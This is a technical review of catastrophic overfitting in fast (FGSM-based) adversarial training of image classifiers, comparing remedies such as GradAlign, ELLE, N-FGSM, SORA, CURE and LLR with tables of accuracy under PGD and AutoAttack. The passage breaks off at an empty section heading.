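In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 gray levels. They compared plain FGSM with a version that moves the image to a random point within the budget before computing the gradient, then takes a step and clips the total change to the budget. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

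| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step of 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks that collapsed were at least as accurate on clean images as most of the others, so clean accuracy does not indicate a collapse. Their accuracy under PGD also fell to zero on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves training accuracy high. Stopping plain FGSM training just before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy at that point was only 71.14%.

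With a random start and a step of 10 gray levels, the network stayed robust for all 30 epochs. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for 7-step PGD. Later work found that the random start only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the random start raised the largest workable perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 only from 6 gray levels to 9. At 10, accuracy under PGD was 0%.

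The limits also depend on the step size and the training schedule. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) used a different learning-rate schedule. Random-start training collapsed when the step was longer than the budget at 8 gray levels, and when it was longer than half the budget at 16.

### Gradient alignment before and after

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a measure of local linearity called gradient alignment, which is the average over images of

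cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Here η changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and 0 if the gradients at the two points are perpendicular. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the alignment, so a network can't improve it merely by responding less to perturbations. But the alignment doesn't measure changes in the gradient's length, so it can be 1 even when the loss is curved.

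In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run, with a budget of 8 gray levels, the collapse came around epoch 23. Within about one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Alignment also declined during 10-step PGD training, but gradually.

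FGSM training starts with a fairly linear loss, which helps explain its early success. A randomly initialized ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 for a randomly initialized network with one convolutional layer, in the limit of many filters and image patches.

Szymkowiak and colleagues found departure scales of less than one gray level in adversarially trained encoders. An alignment of 0.95 across 8 gray levels is compatible with that finding because they measured whole feature vectors in ImageNet networks, while gradient alignment concerns only the loss, in this case on CIFAR-10.

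### How one filter can destroy alignment

The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four 3-by-3 filters, trained with FGSM at a budget of 10 gray levels. Accuracy under PGD and gradient alignment both fell around epoch 6.

One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. Its weights, and the weights connecting it to the output, had grown much larger than those of the other three. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

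The mechanism is easiest to follow in a network with only one filter. The filter produces one ReLU unit for each image patch, and unit i has an output weight uᵢ. The input gradient contains a copy of the filter, scaled by uᵢ, at every patch whose unit is on. If the patches don't overlap, the alignment between the gradients at x and x + η is

S_both / √(S_before · S_after)

S_before is the sum of uᵢ² over the units on at x, S_after is the sum over the units on at x + η, and S_both is the sum over the units on at both points.

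Suppose there are 1,000 patches with equal output weights. An ordinary filter might have 500 units on at each point, with 480 in common, giving an alignment of 0.96. The Laplace filter's responses to a clean image are mostly just below the switching threshold, so perhaps only 20 units are on. A little noise pushes nearly half the units above the threshold. If 500 are then on, including 15 of the original 20, the alignment is 15/√(20 × 500), or 0.15.

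Removing the filter is a direct intervention, so it is good evidence that the filter made the network nonlinear. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because restoring a collapsed network's alignment does not necessarily make it robust again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Later findings point towards the early layers. The deep network that He and colleagues studied depended heavily on a single first-layer channel to recognize FGSM examples. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that a network's earlier layers distort sooner and more severely than its later ones.

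### Random starts, noise and perturbation length

Wong, Rice and Kolter suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether adversarial training needs perturbation values between −ε and +ε. They trained with 10-step PGD but pushed every pixel of the final perturbation to −ε or +ε. The resulting network was 50.64% accurate under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training, so the intermediate values were unnecessary, at least when the training attack was iterative.

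They proposed instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. For a step of size α, clipped to the budget, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, this comes to about 0.89ε, or 7.1 gray levels when ε is 8. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full 8. The Taylor error grows faster than the perturbation, so the linear approximation is more accurate for a smaller perturbation.

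If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a smaller step should do about as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7 gray levels reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD. FGSM with a random start reached 45.60%, and plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

But longer perturbations can also prevent the collapse. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to 2ε to every pixel, computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes a full FGSM step of size ε, without clipping the result back to the budget ε. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change is about 1.53ε, or about 12 gray levels when the budget is 8. N-FGSM stayed robust at budgets where random-start FGSM collapsed.

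De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping cancels part of the gradient step, which leaves the perturbation closer to pure noise, and that larger perturbation budgets needed stronger noise. Step length alone therefore doesn't determine whether training collapses, although shortening the step can help.

N-FGSM does not explicitly penalize nonlinearity, but it produced smooth loss surfaces that resembled those from training with such a penalty. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss implicitly. N-FGSM's success is therefore not evidence that one-step training can work with a highly nonlinear loss.

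### GradAlign

If lost linearity causes the collapse, forcing the loss to stay linear should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this with a penalty called GradAlign, which they added to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))]

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Updating the weights requires differentiating an input gradient with respect to the weights. This operation, called double backpropagation, made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

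The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Each network was trained for 30 epochs at the budget used to test it, and each figure is the average of five runs.

| Training | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
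| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign helped only where training would otherwise have collapsed. At a perturbation budget of 8 gray levels, 2-step PGD didn't collapse, and adding GradAlign made little difference. At 16 gray levels, 2-step PGD collapsed in some runs, and adding GradAlign tripled its average accuracy.

The ImageNet results fit the same pattern. Plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at budgets of 2, 4 or 6 gray levels, and GradAlign changed its accuracy under PGD by less than one percentage point. (Adding a random start did cause a collapse at 6 gray levels, to 0.1% accuracy. It had the opposite effect on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet result comes from a single run.) GradAlign's penalty appears to work by keeping the training attack effective, and there is little sign that greater linearity itself adds robustness.

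Other penalties can also prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with a penalty on the gradient's length, which makes the loss less steep, and separately with CURE, which penalizes the change in the gradient along the FGSM step. At a budget of 8, accuracy under PGD was 46.69% with the length penalty and 47.25% with CURE. At 16, the length penalty was less reliable, averaging 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, while CURE gave 25.38%.

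Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured the Taylor error of the loss along the FGSM step. The error jumped when FGSM training collapsed but stayed negligible under TRADES, a multi-step training method. Penalizing this error in one-step training produced 49.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 8, compared with 45.1% for random-start FGSM. Li and Yu also changed the loss that the training attack maximizes, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

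### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoided the cost of double backpropagation by using only loss values. Their penalty, ELLE, starts with two random points within the budget, x_a and x_b, and mixes them in a random proportion α between 0 and 1:

x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b

A linear loss at the mixture would equal the same mixture of the two losses. ELLE penalizes the squared difference:

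[L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(x_a) − αL(x_b)]²

For example, if the losses at the two points are 1.0 and 2.0, a linear loss would be 1.5 halfway between them. If the actual loss there is 1.2, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. For a smooth loss, the difference before squaring is approximately ½α(1 − α) times the second derivative along the line between the points, so the penalty discourages curvature. This is the same linearity error that *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports for Swin transformers. Unlike gradient alignment, it is an absolute measure.

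ELLE evaluates the loss at three extra points for each image. On the researchers' hardware, training with ELLE took 6.29 minutes, compared with 5.06 for plain FGSM and 15.89 for GradAlign. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that ELLE's overhead depends heavily on the type of graphics processor.

A variant, ELLE-A, leaves the penalty off until the linearity error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average, then applies the penalty at full strength and lets it fade. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE-A after seeing that a network can be somewhat nonlinear without collapsing. During the first 15 epochs, the linearity error was about ten times larger with plain FGSM than with ELLE, but the FGSM-trained network collapsed only later, when the error rose abruptly.

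The table gives their AutoAttack accuracies for a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Dashes mark combinations for which they give no exact figure.

| Training | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 | Budget of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% | – |
| FGSM with ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | – |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | – |
| N-FGSM | – | 20.59% | 10.96% |
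| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | – | 20.48% | 12.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 24.77% | 14.42% |

At a perturbation budget of 16 gray levels, training with noise alone beat every method that penalized nonlinearity, and adding ELLE-A to the noise made no meaningful difference. These results may understate GradAlign's performance, because its clean accuracy varied widely between runs and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had obtained 20.56% accuracy with it under AutoAttack at the same budget.

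The penalties matter more when training is long and the budget is large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs with each method and tested it under 20-step PGD. At a budget of 8 gray levels, N-FGSM reached 41.86% accuracy and ELLE 39.41%. At 16, N-FGSM fell to 13.75% and ELLE to 18.82%. At 26, N-FGSM collapsed to 0.00%, while ELLE kept 14.25%. Noise delays the collapse much longer than an ordinary random start does, but an explicit penalty was more dependable in the hardest settings.

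*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* prevented the collapse in common test settings using penalties that don't target linearity. It borrowed them from methods that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs for every perturbation within the budget. On CIFAR-10, these penalties matched or beat ELLE-A at budgets of 20 gray levels or more. Training for tight bounds favours a network that responds weakly to any perturbation, so it may limit nonlinearity indirectly.

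### Whether lost linearity causes the collapse

Linearity over the whole budget prevents the collapse, because PGD then has no advantage over FGSM. Some nonlinearity must therefore accompany every collapse. Researchers still dispute whether a fall in linearity always leads to a collapse, and what causes that fall.

A fall in linearity doesn't always lead to a collapse. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that a small network kept becoming more robust after its local linearity had fallen. It concludes that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. Consistent with this, the early epochs of FGSM training were successful even though the linearity error was already well above ELLE's.

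In finer measurements, the gradients change direction before robustness disappears. Pan found that the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Accuracy under PGD fell sharply only after that, in about 75 batches. Teymourian and colleagues saw gradient alignment begin to fall at batch 3,775 of an FGSM run, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825.

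This order is only modest evidence that linearity plays a causal role. Once the gradient stops pointing towards harmful perturbations, the training attack becomes weak and the network in effect trains on harmless images. Accuracy under PGD could then decay with a delay, whatever caused the gradient to change.

Training briefly against a stronger attack can reverse the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network with plain FGSM, without random starts, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and was still robust at the end of training. The paper attributes the success of random starts to the same kind of recovery, because a random start can still find a useful attack direction when a collapse begins. However, its run with random starts also collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

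### Distorted paths and SORA

Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee examined the loss along the path that FGSM takes. According to de Jorge and colleagues' summary of this work, a collapsed network's loss peaks sharply along the path, which appears to make FGSM ineffective. Kim, Lee and Lee built a training method on this finding, but it did not prevent the collapse in every setting that de Jorge and colleagues tried.

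Teymourian and colleagues mapped the distortion by applying FGSM steps of different sizes to a network that had collapsed while training at a budget of 8 gray levels. Its accuracy stayed high for a step of 6 gray levels but dropped sharply for a step of 2. When they reversed the step's direction, a step of 6 was harmful and a step of 2 was not. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but fails at others. This fits a result from *Fast is better than free*, where PGD perturbations of a collapsed network more often ended between zero and the edge of the budget.

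A fixed step lets the network lower its training loss by changing its response only around the distance that the attack reaches. SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, therefore varies the step. For each pixel it draws a random step size between zero and a maximum, which it adjusts during training according to

v = (p · g′) / (p · g)

Here g is the gradient at the random starting point, g′ is the gradient at the perturbed image, and p is the sign of g. The denominator is the slope of the loss at the start of the step, and the numerator is the slope in the same direction at the end. If the loss is linear, v equals 1.

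SORA keeps a running average of v and sets the maximum step to α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap, where α₀ is a base step size. The rule comes from treating the loss as quadratic. If the slope falls to a fraction v of its starting value over a distance α₀, the loss peaks at α₀/(1 − v). SORA therefore takes long steps while the loss is nearly linear and shortens them as it begins to curve. Before the cap is applied, the maximum is ten times the base step when v is 0.9 and twice the base step when v is 0.5.

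This takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes g for the attack and can obtain g′ from the backward pass that updates the weights. The cosine between g and g′, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, also gives an early warning. In their FGSM run, it fell at the same time as gradient alignment and before ELLE's linearity error changed.

SORA reportedly prevented the collapse on a range of datasets and architectures with the same settings throughout. Because SORA changes the attack and adds no penalty, this result is evidence that the fixed step contributes to the collapse. The result doesn't separate robustness from linearity, because PertAlign also stayed stable during SORA training.

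### Shortcuts in the data and the weights

Changing the training data can also trigger the collapse. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2023) added small features to the training images. These features helped identify the class but were not enough for robust classification. FGSM training then collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual. Because the added features triggered the collapse in this experiment, the loss of linearity was at most an intermediate step between adding them and losing robustness.

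Whether training collapses also depends on the training images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped training images by the length of their loss gradient and used a fast method called ATTA, with perturbations of up to 12 gray levels and steps of 15 or 18. Training collapsed on the images with large gradients but not on those with small ones.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut inside the network. They argue that a collapsed network has one pathway for ordinary image features and another for the trigger-like patterns in the training perturbations. The FGSM directions they computed for different classes differed clearly at epoch 5, before the collapse, but overlapped almost completely at epoch 20, after it. They conclude that the second pathway dominates the gradient.

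The overlap counts against a theory of class-specific triggers, since perturbations that look alike across classes would seem to carry little information about the label. The theory could still be right if the class pattern is only a small part of each perturbation, and Zhao and colleagues do describe the triggers as weak. Their repair experiments are more persuasive. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images removed the problem temporarily, but it tended to return. Penalizing weights far from their layer's average kept training stable. The penalty's success fits the four-filter network, where one filter's weights had grown out of proportion to the rest.

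### Weight drift

Pan attributes the collapse to the path the weights follow during training. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves. When an FGSM-trained network collapsed, its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

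Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at every point. After the collapse, going from the averaged weights to the current ones removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not tend to bring them back.

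That is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which accuracy under FGSM doubled during the collapse. A gain that large should lower the training loss considerably, so training should favor the change. Pan's paths begin at the averaged weights, which may partly explain the discrepancy, because averaging often lowers the loss by itself.

Weak iterative attacks can also fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a 3-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, although the network still failed under the 10-step attack.

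Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far. On CIFAR-10, the underlying training method collapsed in half of its runs without the resets and in none with them. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8 gray levels. But it penalizes differences between a network's logits on clean and perturbed images, which favours a flat response, so the resets were not alone in keeping the network robust. The resets failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted along with the weights.

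## Training with a penalty on curvature or Taylor error

Adversarial training makes a network more robust and also makes its loss less curved. We can't tell from measurements of trained networks whether the lower curvature causes the robustness or only accompanies it. A more direct test is to train a network to have a nearly linear loss, without minimizing its loss on adversarial examples, and then attack it. CURE and LLR provide this test because they minimize the loss on clean images plus a penalty, so any robustness has to come from the penalty. GradAlign and ELLE don't, because they are used alongside training on FGSM examples.

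### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed curvature regularization, or CURE, to test whether low curvature explains the success of adversarial training. Their ideal penalty was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z with independent standard normal entries, so training doesn't need to compute the eigenvalues. The difference between the gradients at two points a distance h apart gives an estimate of Hz.

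Averaging over many random directions would still be slow, since each one needs its own gradient. It would also be wasteful, because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore chose one direction per image, that of the FGSM step, because the gradient tends to lie close to the most curved direction. The penalty is

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², where z = sign(g) / ‖sign(g)‖

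If the gradient is the same at both points, the penalty is zero, however steep the loss is. Using the gradient itself as the direction gave almost identical results.

They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five and then keeping it there. The paper describes pixel values as running from 0 to 255, and on that scale a step of Euclidean length 1.5 changes each value by only 0.03 gray levels. On a 0-to-1 scale the change would be 6.9 gray levels, which fits better with their aim of measuring the gradient over distances relevant to attacks.

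The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 gray levels. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
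| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE's accuracy under attack was 83% of adversarial training's with the smaller network and 90% with the larger one. On SVHN, its accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 12 gray levels was 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain these results. With 100 PGD steps instead of 20, the larger network's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from loss values without using gradients. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 also had very similar curvature to an adversarially fine-tuned one, and its curvature fell in random directions as well as in the penalized direction.

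FGSM training moves images in the same direction as CURE, but it often collapses because curvature in the loss near the image can weaken the attack. This curvature raises CURE's penalty because it changes the gradient between the original image and the moved one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature is a driving effect of adversarial training, not a by-product. They suggest that CURE falls short because a curvature penalty misses higher-order effects or because the settings were poorly chosen. Their result is good evidence that training can produce robustness without adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that linearity is responsible, because the penalty could also have made the loss less steep.

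### LLR

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, by Qin, Martens and colleagues, penalizes the Taylor error instead of the change in gradient. They first trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. During training they measured γ, the largest Taylor error of the loss within a perturbation budget of 8 gray levels. γ was around 10 with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 with four or more, and they report that the loss became increasingly linear as the number of steps grew.

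Robustness changed at the same point. Accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 0% after training with one or two steps, and 45.9%, 46.0% and 46.1% after training with 4, 8 and 16. Since accuracy barely improved beyond four steps, most of the association between linearity and robustness comes from the jump between two and four. The failure with one or two steps resembles catastrophic overfitting.

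No perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than its first-order change plus γ. The local linearity regularizer, or LLR, therefore trains the network to minimize the clean loss plus a penalty on each of these two terms:

L(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ*|

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest Taylor error, and the constants λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. For each batch, training searches for δ* with a few gradient steps, computes both penalties there and updates the weights. If the clean loss is 0.2, the gradient predicts a loss of 0.5 at δ*, and the actual loss there is 0.9, then the Taylor error is 0.4 and the first-order change is 0.3. The penalty on first-order change measures the slope only along δ*, so it can miss a steeper rise in another direction.

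For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues compared LLR with their own versions of other methods on a WideResNet-40-8. All the networks in the table use softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth alternative to ReLU. The attacks have a budget of 8 gray levels. The untargeted attack raises whichever wrong logit is highest, while the multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
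|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR was slightly worse than adversarial training under the untargeted attack and three points better under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues argue that a weak attack gives a more accurate estimate of robustness when the loss is linear. But TRADES, which has no linearity penalty, lost even less accuracy than LLR going from the untargeted attack to the stronger one.

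Other changes to training mattered about as much as the choice of penalty. With ReLU instead of softplus, the adversarially trained network reached only 46.89% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. Qin and colleagues' version of CURE, on a slightly smaller WideResNet, reached 45.43%, compared with 37.57% for the published network. They attribute the improvement largely to the learning-rate schedule. CURE's original shortfall is therefore weak evidence of how well a curvature penalty can work.

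On ImageNet, with a ResNet-152 and a budget of 4 gray levels, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% against 69.2%. LLR trained in 7 hours and adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware, because LLR searched for δ* with two gradient steps and adversarial training used 30. These accuracies were measured on 1,000 images, and Qin and colleagues did not run the multi-targeted attack, which would have had to try every class. At a budget of 16 gray levels, LLR needed ten steps, its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, and its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, about the same as adversarial training's 6.3%.

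The penalty reduces computation because training with it needs fewer search steps to avoid failing. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with only two steps, using either adversarial training or the Taylor-error term alone. Under the multi-targeted attack, the adversarially trained network had 0% accuracy, and the network trained with the Taylor-error term had 44.5%. With one step, training with the Taylor-error term also failed, giving 1.6% accuracy. Training with a weak search can apparently leave Taylor error that the search misses, much as training with a weak attack can leave adversarial examples that the attack misses.

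### Results under AutoAttack

Many defences that first looked strong turned out to depend on gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and ran it on 49 published networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for every network except the one trained with LLR, and for thirteen networks it was more than ten percentage points lower.

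| CIFAR-10 network | Originally reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |

LLR's figure held up partly because Qin and colleagues had already used a thorough attack, with 200 steps from each of 180 starting points. The two CURE networks lost between 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as the adversarially trained network. This suggests that the CURE networks' robustness was real, although CURE remained 5.5 points behind adversarial training on the larger network.

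AutoAttack's component attacks also give little sign of gradient masking. Its random search, which uses no gradients, left the LLR network with 60.0% accuracy and the larger CURE network with 47.7%. The gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy further on both networks, so the gradients still pointed towards damaging perturbations.

LLR's lead over Mądry and colleagues' network also reflects a different architecture, activation function and training schedule, so the comparison doesn't show that a linearity penalty is better than adversarial training. A later adversarially trained network by Rice, Wong and Kolter kept 53.42% accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests, slightly more than LLR.

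### Steep and shallow lines

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call CURE's success somewhat surprising, because the 2014 hypothesis was that adversarial examples arise because networks are "too linear". The apparent contradiction comes from treating linearity and steepness as the same property. Four hypothetical two-class networks illustrate the difference. In each, the correct class leads by 5 logits, and an attack can change an image by up to 4 gray levels. The predicted label changes if the lead falls below zero.

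| How the lead falls | Initial fall per gray level | Predicted lead after 4 gray levels | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep straight line | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Shallow straight line | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shallow at first, then steeper | 0.5 | 3 | −1.8 |
| Steep at first, then levelling off | 2 | −3 | 2.2 |

Of the two straight lines, only the steep one changes the label. Linearity makes a network's response predictable, but the steepness of that response makes the network vulnerable. The 2014 argument is in effect a comparison of the steep line with the curve that levels off, while the CURE paper compares the shallow line with the curve that gets steeper.

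Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, combine these properties in a single condition. In terms of the lead, no perturbation of size ε can change the label if

lead − ω ≥ ε × slope

Here the slope is the gradient's size in the dual norm, and ω is the furthest the lead can fall below its first-order prediction within the budget. A network is therefore safe if its lead is large, its slope is small and its first-order prediction is accurate. In the table, the shallow straight line satisfies the condition with 3 logits to spare. The line that gets steeper has the same slope but an ω of 4.8, so it fails the condition. The line that levels off also fails, even though the attack doesn't change its label, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

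Robustness depends on the lead as well as the slope. Scaling down all the logits reduces both in proportion, so the network is as easy to fool as before. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why some defences that reduce gradients don't improve robustness. Including a loss on clean images helps prevent this scaling, because the loss is lower when the lead is larger.

CURE and LLR penalize both upward and downward bends in the response, including the levelling-off that would protect a steep network. This may be an advantage in practice, because a response that levels off along the gradient can still be steep in another direction, as in networks with masked gradients. When the response is nearly linear, training can limit it over the whole perturbation budget by controlling the slope at the image.

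### How much of the benefit comes from a smaller slope

A network can reduce both CURE's penalty and LLR's Taylor-error term by making its logits less sensitive to the input, although neither term measures slope directly. Cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the logits, so it is curved even when the logits are linear in the input. Steeper logits change more under the same perturbation and so move farther along that curve.

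The linear two-class model whose lead falls from 5 to −0.9 shows how strong this effect can be. The Taylor error of its loss is about 1.2. With weights that kept the initial lead at 5 but limited the worst-case fall to 0.59, the error would be about 0.0014, more than 800 times smaller. If CURE's step covered the same distance, its penalty would fall by a factor of more than a million. The logits are exactly linear in both cases, so the entire reduction comes from making them less steep.

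Qin and colleagues proved a related result. If p is the probability of the correct class, then for any perturbation within the budget,

|g·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e) / p)

The remainder e is the error of an approximation that treats the logits as linear but keeps the curvature of the softmax. When e is negligible, a small Taylor error forces the first-order change in loss to be small too. With p = 0.9, for example, the first-order change can't exceed 0.47 when γ = 0.1, or 0.047 when γ = 0.001. The paper presents this as a reason why penalizing γ alone can be enough, but it also means that such a penalty can't isolate the effect of linearity.

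Qin and colleagues also tested their method without the explicit slope term, keeping the Taylor-error term. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-8, accuracy under the multi-targeted attack fell from 51.13% to 49.38%, still slightly above adversarial training's 48.79%. Removing the slope term had a larger effect on ImageNet, where accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 47.0% to 41.3%. The remaining robustness can't all be credited to linearity, because the Taylor-error term may also have reduced the slope. They did not report results with the slope term alone.

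Srinivas and colleagues compared CURE with a penalty on the gradient's length on CIFAR-100. Both methods reduced the average gradient length equally, but the CURE network had higher normalised curvature, 116 against 89. Yet the two networks' accuracies under PGD differed by at most one percentage point at four Euclidean budgets from 0.05 to 0.2. In this experiment, CURE offered no clear benefit beyond that of reducing the gradient's length.

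A slope penalty can also work on its own at a larger scale. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trains an ImageNet Swin transformer to minimize its clean loss plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. This added term penalizes the first-order prediction of how much the loss can rise under a max-norm budget. The table compares the model's robustness under AutoAttack with that from adversarial training.

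| Training | Clean | 1 gray level | 2 gray levels | 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the slope penalty and adversarial training grew from 0.4 points at one gray level to 4.5 at four. We would expect this from a penalty on the first-order change, since it leaves out the Taylor error, which grows faster than the perturbation. The comparison may understate the gap at small budgets, because the adversarial training used a budget of four gray levels throughout. Each batch took about 63% as long with the slope penalty as with adversarial training.

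But this success depended on a smooth activation function. In a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, the same penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and hardly improved robustness. With GELUs instead, the network's clean and robust accuracies were very close to those of an adversarially trained version. A likely explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly where a unit switches on or off, so a small gradient at the image is a weaker guide to the gradient nearby.

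Slope penalties can control nonlinearity in other ways too. Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient's length from the loss at two points:

[L(x + hd) − L(x)] / h

Here d is the gradient direction, scaled to length one. The penalty is the square of the loss's average slope over the whole step, so it also discourages a loss that starts flat and then rises. For example, if the loss rises as t² with distance t, its slope at the image is zero, but its average slope over a step of 0.1 is 0.1. The method avoids double backpropagation and made ImageNet training only about 50% slower than normal.

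### Building low curvature into the network

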